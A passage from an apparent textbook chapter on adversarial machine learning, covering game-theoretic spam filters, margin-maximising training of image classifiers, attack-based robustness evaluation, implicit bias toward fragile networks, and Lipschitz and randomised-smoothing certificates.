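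The simplest choice is the linear loss ℓ(z) = z, for a sender who wants every email to have a low score. All emails then move by the same amount, which lowers every score by κ = ‖w‖²/c. To have zero hinge loss after the response, a spam message must originally score at least 1 + κ, and a legitimate one at most −(1 − κ). Brückner and Scheffer point out that this is an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. If the filter has an unpenalised constant b, the solution is the ordinary SVM with the same weights and κ added to b, which shifts the boundary. For the four points, c = 2 gives κ = 0.5 and a boundary at −0.5, the same as in the free-range example.

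Brückner and Scheffer also use the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^z), which flattens out for negative scores, so the sender has little reason to alter email that already gets through. In the worst-case version, the sender's loss is the negative of the provider's loss. The table below shows where each of the four emails would move in response to the original filter (w = 1, b = 0) if c = 2. The last column is for a spammer like the one in Dalvi and colleagues, who moves an email only to get it across the boundary and has a reach of 2.

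| Original position | Worst case, hinge loss | Linear loss | Logistic loss | Spammer with reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (legitimate) | −3 | −3.5 | −3.02 | −3 |
| −1 (legitimate) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.12 | −1 |
| 1 (spam) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Just below 0 |
| 3 (spam) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.54 | 3 |

The difference in motives is clearest for the legitimate email at −1. In the worst case, its sender spends effort making it look more like spam, which no real sender would want to do. A provider who plans for this has less room to guard against spammers. Under the linear and logistic losses, the same email moves away from the boundary, which helps the provider.

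The spam at 3 shows a limitation of the smooth losses. Under these losses, its sender alters the message to lower its score, even though the filter still blocks it. A spammer who cares only about delivery would leave the message unchanged, and so would the strategic agents in Hardt and colleagues' model.

Brückner and Scheffer used real email to check whether their model treats spammers and legitimate senders differently. With the logistic loss and c = 4, the model predicted that senders would add or delete about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. With c = 64, the figures were about 16 and zero. The model penalised changes to both kinds of email equally, so the difference comes from what the senders stand to gain.

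Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version in which each example has both a true label y and a label z that the sender wants. A spam message would have y = +1 and z = −1, while a legitimate email would have −1 for both. The sender minimises

(w·x′ − z)² + c‖x′ − x‖².

When both players have squared losses, one can find the global optimum, and Wei and colleagues give a faster way to do so. But the squared loss describes a spammer oddly. If the sender's target is z = −1 and an email already scores −3, the sender would alter the email to raise its score toward −1.

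All these Stackelberg models let the sender see the filter. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider this pessimistic, since email providers do not publish full details of their security. They instead study a game in which both sides choose at the same time. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. If there are several equilibria and the two sides aim for different ones, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for either. The paper corrects a flaw in an earlier proof and gives new conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. The Stackelberg version does not need a unique equilibrium, and it fits the case of a spammer who can test messages against the filter before sending them.

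### Tests on later email

Brückner and Scheffer compared the filters on four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails, sorted by date. They trained each filter 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 emails, and tested it on the rest in 20 consecutive blocks. The changes in the spam came from real spammers rather than simulated attacks, but those spammers were responding to the filters of the time, not to the ones in the experiment.

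Each filter's score was the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). With 20 blocks in each of four collections, there were 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table gives the number of statistically significant wins and losses for the filter in each row.

| Filter | Against the ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression | Against the worst-case Stackelberg filter |
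|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, worst case | 50–8 | 29–0 | |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | 46–17 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | 48–9 |
| Simultaneous moves (Nash) | 72–0 | 72–0 | 57–2 |

Logistic regression is the fairer baseline for the Stackelberg filters, because they all use the logistic loss for the provider. Even the worst-case filter never did significantly worse than logistic regression, so assuming an opponent with implausible motives was better than ignoring the opponent. The filters that assumed a self-interested sender usually did better still. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss beat the simultaneous one 16 times and lost 14 times, so the results do not show which order of moves is more realistic.

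The advantage of the game-based filters also depended on how much the email had changed. One collection covered only about three months, and most of the methods performed about equally well on it. Brückner and Scheffer think its training and test emails came from nearly the same distribution. On the email provider's collection, which ran from 2007 to 2010, their advantage shrank as the number of training emails rose from 50 to 3,200, while the differences in computing time grew.

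## Training image classifiers to enlarge their margins

A formula gives the distance from any email to the boundary of a linear spam filter, but there is no such formula for neural networks, the usual classifiers for images. Someone who wants to enlarge a network's margins must first estimate them by searching for the boundary, and errors in that search can make a network look much safer than it is.

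### Why a network's margin has no formula

A network with K classes computes K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest one. For an example whose true class is y, the output margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − (the highest other score),

which is positive when the prediction is right. The margin is the length of the shortest move that brings the output margin down to zero:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0.

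Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call the move that attains this minimum the shortest successful perturbation, δ*.

The linear distance formula relies on the score changing at the same rate everywhere, but in a network the rate varies. Suppose the output margin at some image is 2 and falls by 1 per unit of movement in a certain direction. The linear formula would put the boundary at a distance of 2. But if the output margin starts to fall by 5 per unit after the first half unit, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.8. A small colour photograph has about 3,000 features, and the nearest boundary point may lie in any direction. Finding it is a non-convex optimisation problem, and a search can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest.

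### How MMA training raises the margin

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, aims to minimise

Σ max{0, d_max − d(xᵢ)} + β Σ J(xⱼ).

The first sum runs over the examples the network currently classifies correctly, and the second over those it gets wrong. J is an ordinary classification loss, and β sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum is a hinge loss on distance in input space. With d_max = 12, an image with a margin of 3 contributes 9, and an image with a margin of 15 contributes nothing. The cap d_max therefore focuses training on the images that are still easy to attack. Unlike the SVM, which maximises the smallest margin in the data set, this objective raises the average margin, up to the cap.

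Gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss, but d(x) is the result of a search, so it is not obvious how to differentiate a loss that contains it. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small training step that lowers the loss at x + δ*, the nearest boundary point, increases the margin. The output margin is zero at that point, and every shorter move leaves the image on the correct side. Raising the output margin there puts that point on the correct side too, so the nearest boundary point is now further away. In the example above, where the boundary was at 0.8 and the output margin was falling by 5 per unit, a training step that raises the output margin by 0.1 at the boundary point moves the boundary out by about 0.02. Raising the output margin at the original image might not move the boundary at all.

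Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the output margin unstable, because the incorrect class with the highest score can change. They replaced the maximum of the incorrect classes' scores with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of those scores. The approximation is never smaller than the true maximum, so the search stops slightly before the real boundary and training raises a lower bound on the margin. The smooth loss has the same gradient direction as cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, so MMA training applies cross-entropy to images that it has moved to the boundary.

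To find δ*, Ding and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever it has moved too far. Their version, AN-PGD, works as follows for each correctly classified image:

1. Run PGD with a starting limit on distance, which gives a perturbation δ₁.
2. Keep the direction of δ₁ and discard its length.
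3. If the network still classifies x + δ₁ correctly, search further out along that direction, up to 1.05 times d_max. If it does not, search between x and x + δ₁.
4. Halve the search interval ten times to locate the point where the smooth loss crosses zero, and return the perturbation that reaches it.

If the resulting length is below d_max, the moved image joins the training batch. The length also becomes the image's starting limit in the next pass through the data, so each image has its own perturbation size, which changes as the network does. If PGD finds a poor direction, however, the estimated distance is too long.

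Training only on moved images made the loss so flat around the originals that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore weighted the loss one third on the original images and two thirds on the moved images. In one pair of networks with the same cap, this lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4% and raised average robust accuracy from 21.1% to 22.5%. They attribute this unexpected result to the stronger attacks that a steeper loss allows during training.

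### Adversarial training with a fixed radius

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation radius ε for every image. Ding and colleagues compared lowering the worst-case loss within that radius with raising the margin. Let the loss be the negative of the output margin, so that it is zero on the decision boundary, and let ρ be the highest loss within ε before a training step. A step that lowers this highest loss cannot shorten the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to ρ. The effect on the margin depends on ε.

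If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the perturbation is δ*, so training raises the margin directly. If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative and the loss reaches it before the boundary, so training raises a lower bound on the margin.

If the training radius ε is larger than an image's margin, the highest loss within that radius, ρ, is positive, and the loss reaches ρ only beyond the decision boundary. Training then raises an upper bound on the margin, which may not increase the margin itself. For example, suppose an image has a margin of 3, the training radius is 8, and the highest loss within that radius is 5. A training step could lower the highest loss to 4 and still shrink the margin from 3 to 2.

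The result assumes that the attack finds the highest loss, and it holds only approximately for cross-entropy. But it fits what Ding and colleagues found when they tracked the margins of 500 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured margins as straight-line distances. After training with a fixed radius of ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while some other margins had grown beyond 2.5, so the training had mostly enlarged the margins of images that were already fairly safe. With MMA training and a cap of 3, 20.4% had margins below 0.05.

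The analysis also suggests starting with a small ε and increasing it gradually, so that ε stays below most of the margins. When Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε fixed at 24/255, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. A linear classifier likewise learns nothing useful when the assumed perturbations are too large. Raising ε gradually to 24/255 instead gave a clean accuracy of 58.4%.

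### Results on digits and photographs

Ding and colleagues tested their networks with many runs of PGD and with attacks they computed on other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ attacks, which may change each pixel value by up to the stated number of steps on a scale of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of 4 | Attack of 8 | Attack of 16 |
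|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| ε raised gradually to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

The cap affected clean accuracy much less than ε did. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while doubling ε from 8 to 16 lowered it by sixteen. This is useful to a defender who does not know how large an attacker's perturbations will be. But MMA training was not the best method in the comparison. TRADES, which trains with separate terms for accuracy and robustness, had about the same clean accuracy as MMA with a cap of 32 and did much better against attacks of 4 and 8. It did worse only against attacks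 of 16 or more, by less than two points.

Ding and colleagues also estimated the distance to the boundary on 1,000 test images for the networks they trained against straight-line perturbations. The average was 0.09 for the ordinary network and 1.09 for MMA with a cap of 3. Training with a fixed ε of 2.5 gave a slightly larger average, 1.19, but clean accuracy on those images was 65.2%, compared with 81.2% for MMA.

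On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, robustness came with very little loss of clean accuracy. The ordinary network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against changes of 0.3 per pixel. MMA training with a cap of 0.45 gave 99.0% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 92.6% against changes of 0.3 and 85.2% against changes of 0.4. Training with ε fixed at 0.3 did almost as well against changes of 0.3 but gave only 0.2% against changes of 0.4. Raising ε gradually to 0.45 did slightly better than MMA, with 93.3% and 87.3% against the same two sizes of change. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is too easy to need a separate radius for each image.

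### Stronger attacks

An attack can fail even when the boundary is close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as two reasons it can miss perturbations that would succeed. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes neither its labels nor its margins, but it makes the network so confident that the computed gradient of this loss can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

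Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The first uses cross-entropy. The second targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that divides the output margin by another difference between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change the loss. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

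Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from published papers, none of which had random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. For the MMA network with a cap of 32, robust accuracy against CIFAR-10 attacks of 8/255 fell from 47.2% to 41.4%. PGD with cross-entropy left it at 50.1%, so most of the drop came from attacks aimed at particular wrong classes. Robust accuracy fell less for other MMA networks, from 92.6% to 91.4% on MNIST for changes of 0.3, and from 66.2% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of 0.5 in straight-line distance.

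The correction reversed one comparison. In Ding and colleagues' tests, an earlier network trained with a fixed radius had a robust accuracy of 44.7%, 2.5 points below the MMA network. AutoAttack reduced that figure only to 44.0%, which put the earlier network 2.6 points ahead. The original attacks had therefore overestimated the MMA network's robustness by more than the earlier network's. This does not show that a fixed radius is the better method, because the earlier network was also larger.

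RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, ranked MMA 84th of 99 entries on CIFAR-10 in April 2026. The leaderboard's figures are still upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. A lower limit requires a certified margin, one that has been proved rather than estimated.

### Two other ways to enlarge margins

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared two other methods that try to enlarge margins in input space. The simpler one comes from *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018). It treats the network as linear around each image and applies the linear distance formula there:

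estimated distance = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖∗,

where j is a wrong class and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. The training loss is then max{0, T − estimated distance} for a target distance T. For a misclassified image the estimate is negative, so the loss is larger than T. This is much cheaper than searching for the boundary, but it can be badly wrong. In the earlier example it would give 2 instead of 0.8. To save computation, the method also treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights.

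The more complex method is Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). It responds to the problem that moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. DyART gives priority to images with small margins through the loss

(1/α) exp(−αd) if d is below the target, and 0 otherwise.

DyART's loss applies only to correctly classified images, so DyART first trains the network normally for a burn-in period. It then uses FAB to find the nearest boundary point, repeating the linear approximation from successive points. It searches on a smoothed version of the boundary to avoid a separate calculation for each wrong class. Its formula for how the margin changes with the network's weights is inspired by the one in MMA training.

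Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simpler method to see which helped. They used VGG-16, a fairly small network, with CIFAR-10 and attacks of 8/255. They left out the 10 million synthetic images and the weight averaging used in the original DyART experiments. For each method, the table shows the version that did best against the improved PGD attack with cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Improved PGD alone | AutoAttack |
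|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple method | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| With FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With FAB and smoothed boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The simple method with burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential loss looked much better than DyART against the single attack, but it had almost no robust accuracy against AutoAttack. Nearly every test image therefore had a successful perturbation within 8/255, which the single attack had failed to find. The constant denominator may explain this failure, because a training step can raise the estimated distance by raising the output margin alone, and large output margins make the gradient of cross-entropy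 vanish.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss are effective and that a more accurate distance estimate is not necessarily helpful. I doubt the first conclusion because AutoAttack reduces the robust accuracy of those versions to almost zero. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the exponential loss from that of its weight. With a weight of 25, the exponential loss did no better than burn-in alone, and they did not try a weight of 1,000 with the original loss. Their other conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the margin matters, has better support, since DyART was the only method that used such a gradient and the only one with substantial robust accuracy against AutoAttack. But DyART also differed from the other versions in its combination of components, and the comparison used only one network architecture.

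### The leading methods in 2026

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255 was 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is very large and was trained on data that included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a modified version of the network as the most robust, at 75.3%, but RobustBench ranks that version second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

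The leading methods do not appear to maximise margins explicitly, by measuring each image's margin and trying to increase it. DyART was 18th, with a robust accuracy of 63.9%, and the titles and notes for the 17 entries above it refer mainly to more training data, different architectures and combinations of networks. This evidence is indirect, because RobustBench does not list training losses. Whether these methods maximise margins also depends on the definition. Brooks and colleagues include TRADES, although it does not measure the distance to the boundary, and according to Ding and colleagues' analysis, ordinary adversarial training raises a lower bound on many margins.

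With a larger network and the synthetic images, DyART's robust accuracy on RobustBench was almost twice what Brooks and colleagues measured, which suggests that network size and the added images matter a lot.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. In the CIFAR-10 comparison for attacks of 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The gap was 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match. For a company that faces few attacks, this loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit of robustness.

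In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed data with one moderately reliable feature and many features that are each weakly related to the label. Adding up the weak features gives very accurate predictions, but an attacker can reverse those predictions by shifting every feature slightly, as with the earlier classifier with 100 equal weights. On data like these, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust.

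Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 with evidence that, in common image data sets, images from different classes are well separated compared with the size of the usual attacks. If images with different labels are always more than 2r apart, a classifier can give every point within r of an image that image's label without giving any point two labels. Such a classifier labels every image correctly and has a margin of at least r.

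This argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for such images, but training may not find it. A network has to infer the right labels around images it has never seen, which may take far more examples than ordinary classification. Leaderboard results give this explanation some support. Trained without synthetic images, the Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss method had a clean accuracy of 85.3% and a robust accuracy of 57.1%. With 20 million synthetic images and a slightly shallower network, it reached 92.2% and 67.7%. Both accuracies rose, which suggests that they are not strictly opposed at this level.

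With 10 million synthetic images, DyART had a clean accuracy of 93.7%, which is 1.1 points below the ordinary network of the same architecture on RobustBench and 2.3 points below the figure Bunzel uses for that network. The gap is much larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, Bunzel found an average gap of 14 points between robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture.

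## Neural networks that maximise a margin and are still easy to fool

Training by gradient descent enlarges a margin in many neural networks, even when the loss was not designed to do so. This margin measures the network's scores relative to the size of its weights, whereas robustness depends on how far an opponent must move an input to change its classification. The two measures are equivalent in a linear classifier, but in a neural network they can differ so much that training favours fragile networks over robust ones.

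### From a gap in scores to a distance

The output margin m(x) is a gap between two scores. To turn it into a distance, we need to know how fast it can change. Suppose that for any two inputs x and x′

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the gap, the fastest rate at which it can change anywhere. A move δ then lowers the gap by at most L‖δ‖, so m(x + δ) is at least m(x) − L‖δ‖. The gap stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L, and the distance to the decision boundary therefore satisfies

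d(x) ≥ m(x)/L.

The two sides are equal for a linear classifier, where L is the dual norm ‖w‖∗, but for a network the right-hand side is only a lower bound.

A network with a gap of 3 at some image and a Lipschitz constant of 30 has a guaranteed radius of 0.1. Multiplying all its scores by ten raises the gap to 30 and the constant to 300, so the radius and every label stay the same. A second network with a gap of only 1 and a constant of 2 has a guaranteed radius of 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a large output margin is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known to be small.

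The bound can underestimate the distance to the decision boundary. In the previous section's example, an output margin of 2 reached zero at a distance of 0.8, but its steepest fall was 5 per unit of distance, so the bound guarantees only 0.4. The linear estimate that Brooks and colleagues tested overestimates the distance.

### The margin that gradient descent enlarges

Gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction of the SVM solution when the data are separable. Lyu and Li (2019) proved a partial counterpart for networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its scores by cᵏ. Many networks built from ReLU units, which output max{0, z} for an input z, are homogeneous without their constant terms, with k equal to the number of layers.

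Scaling up the weights of such a network enlarges every output margin without changing a label. Lyu and Li therefore study the normalised margin,

(smallest output margin on the training data) / ‖θ‖ᵏ,

where θ is the vector of all the weights. Their result needs a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and a moment in training when the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example has the right label. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. The difference between the smoothed and exact versions shrinks to zero as the weights grow. For ReLU networks the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

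In the two-class case, with labels y of +1 or −1 and a single score f, the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the SVM problem with the network's weights in place of w. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions that any solution must meet. These conditions guarantee the best solution for a linear classifier but not for a network, so gradient descent may not reach the largest normalised margin.

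Lyu and Li expected the growing margin to help against attacks. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the straight-line distance to the decision boundary, and in their experiments longer training noticeably improved robustness on training and test images. But the margin grows slowly. On handwritten digits, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data with a constant step size, and about 0.0012 when they let the step size grow as the loss fell.

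### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found data on which this tendency is harmful. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons,

f(x) = Σ vⱼ max{0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ},

which are homogeneous of order 2 even with the constants bⱼ. The training set has n examples with d features each. Every example has length √d, and each class makes up at least some fixed share of the data. The examples must also be nearly perpendicular to one another. If p is the largest absolute value of xᵢ·xⱼ for two different examples, the theorem requires

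n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Under these conditions, every KKT point of the margin problem is a network that a single vector z can fool on every training example. This vector is proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting z from any positive example makes its score −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example makes its score 1 or higher. The length of z is at most of order √(d/n). If n is proportional to d and p stays bounded, this length does not grow with d, although the examples have length √d. For random points on the sphere, with n of order √d/log d, the length of z is about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

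The attack works because the first-order conditions make each neuron's weight vector a combination of training examples. Moving an input slightly towards each of n examples from the other class shifts the score in the same direction each time, so the total effect grows in proportion to n. The length of the total move grows only as √n, because the examples are nearly perpendicular. The earlier classifier with 100 equal weights had the same weakness.

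Robust networks exist for the same data. Vardi and colleagues construct one with a separate neuron for each training example, and a negative constant bⱼ keeps that neuron at zero for all other examples. A small change to an input then affects only one neuron. If the inner product of any two examples is at most cd in absolute value, for some c below 1, an example must move more than (1 − c)√d/4 for its label to flip. No network could raise this distance beyond a constant multiple of √d, because the examples are at most 2√d apart.

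Their worked example has d data points, half of them positive, each with the value √d in a different feature and zero elsewhere. Both the robust network and a similar network without the constants give every point an output margin of exactly 1. In the network without the constants, a perturbation of length 2√2 changes a positive point's score from 1 to −1, for any d. The table covers the case d = 10,000 and adds a still smaller network, with one neuron per class. The weights in each network's two layers are scaled to minimise the sum of their squares without changing the scores.

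| Network | ‖θ‖² | Distance guaranteed by ‖θ‖² | Actual distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with constants | About 20,000 | 0.0001 | At least 50 |
| One neuron per example, no constants | 200 | 0.01 | About 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no constants | 2.8 | 0.71 | 1 |

The third column follows from the Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz constant of such a network is at most Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, and this is at most ½‖θ‖², so an output margin of 1 guarantees a distance of at least 2/‖θ‖². Maximising the normalised margin maximises this guarantee, but the guarantee is a very poor guide to the actual distance. The robust network has by far the weakest guarantee of the three and by far the greatest distance, so a method that selects for small weights will not choose it.

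The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights from which the loss reaches zero. Because z depends only on the data, the same perturbation works on every network of this kind that gradient flow might converge to. However, the theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and it requires fewer examples than features. Vardi and colleagues relax the second condition by applying it only to the examples with the smallest output margin, but the number of such examples is hard to predict.

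Their experiments suggest that the result extends to larger data sets. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on random points with random labels, using d features, with d between 100 and 1,000, and up to d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples had output margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, the networks could not learn to classify new points, so these experiments do not show whether a network that classifies new data well would be equally fragile.

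### Good accuracy on new data does not prevent it

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, answered that question for clustered data. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each point is its cluster's centre plus normally distributed noise, and all points in a cluster share a label. Opposite classes are therefore far apart. If they were close together, no classifier could be robust, and the failure would not be due to the training method.

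With k clusters and at least k training examples, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow converges to a network that is accurate on new data, even if it has many more weights than there are examples. However, a perturbation much shorter than √d changes the sign of this network's score on a test example, while another network with one hidden layer would need a perturbation of length proportional to √d. As before, the shorter perturbation depends on the distribution of the data and not on the example or network.

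Frei and colleagues remove both main limits of the earlier theorem by considering test examples and allowing large training sets, but they limit the number of clusters, k. If each cluster is about as wide as its centre's distance from the origin and the centres point in random directions, k can be of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. If the clusters are tight and their centres are exactly perpendicular, k can be nearly proportional to d. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not establish that the same mechanism makes deep image classifiers fragile.

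### A different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the problem to the directions in which the neurons point. They assume K tight clusters, some labelled positive and the rest negative, whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In their account, the neurons of a trained ReLU network point in only two directions, the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones. This is the one-neuron-per-class network in the table, on a different scale. It classifies clean data well, but an attack only slightly longer than 1/√K defeats it, because the attack can shift an input a little along all K centres at once.

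They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, in which a neuron with weights w outputs

max{0, w·x}ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. The extra factor shrinks the output of a neuron that points between several clusters. With 50 positive clusters, the cosine between their average direction and any one centre is 1/√50, so for p = 3 a neuron pointing in the average direction produces a fiftieth of its ReLU output at each centre, while a neuron pointing straight at one centre keeps its full output there. This pushes training towards giving each cluster its own neuron.

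The network with a neuron for each cluster withstands attacks of size almost √2/2, or about 0.71, for any p of at least 2. For K = 100, the ReLU network withstands only about 0.1. Centres of opposite classes are √2 apart, so no classifier could guarantee more than 0.71 at the centres of both classes, and pReLU achieves nearly the largest possible margin in this setting.

Min and Vidal prove these radii for two explicit classifiers, when the number of features is large or the clusters are tight. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. The conjecture assumes small starting weights, a wide network, enough data and a p of at least 3 but not too large. A very large p would make almost every neuron's output close to zero and stall the training. They also report that, on real data sets, networks with one hidden layer are much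 more robust with pReLU than with ReLU.

### Turning the Lipschitz bound into a certificate

A defender who wants a guarantee can control the Lipschitz constant directly. Brau and colleagues state the resulting certificate for straight-line distance as

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L),

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The √2 appears because a change of length 1 in that vector can lower one score and raise another by 1/√2 each, which changes the gap by √2. The certificate takes a single run of the network and holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It shows only that the prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius too.

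The main difficulty is obtaining a small L. The constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, but for an ordinary network this product is usually far too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a product of 1,024, but the network's true constant may be lower, because the changes that one layer stretches most may not be the ones that the next layer stretches. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They can push the weights towards orthogonal matrices with a penalty, compute them with a formula that allows only orthogonal matrices, or restrict each training step to such matrices. Attention layers, the core of most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

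A constant of 1 does not by itself make the gaps large. The usual remedy is a loss such as

max{0, √2 Lε − m(x)},

which is zero once the certified radius reaches a target ε. It is again a hinge loss, but the fixed L prevents the network from lowering it just by scaling up the scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced a smooth version in 2018, which applies cross-entropy after handicapping the correct class.

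Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, does not require control of the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. For two classes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning label's probability (above one half), and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, since a point at distance D from a flat boundary keeps its label with probability Φ(D/σ), so the radius equals D. The method works with any network, but p can only be estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and reducing that chance takes more runs of the network. The guarantee also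 applies only to the majority vote, not to the original classifier.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say they achieve the best results for networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant. Their network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal at each training step and replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts. The table uses their figures to compare it with BRONet, a leading method from 2025, at straight-line distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

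| Data set and method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
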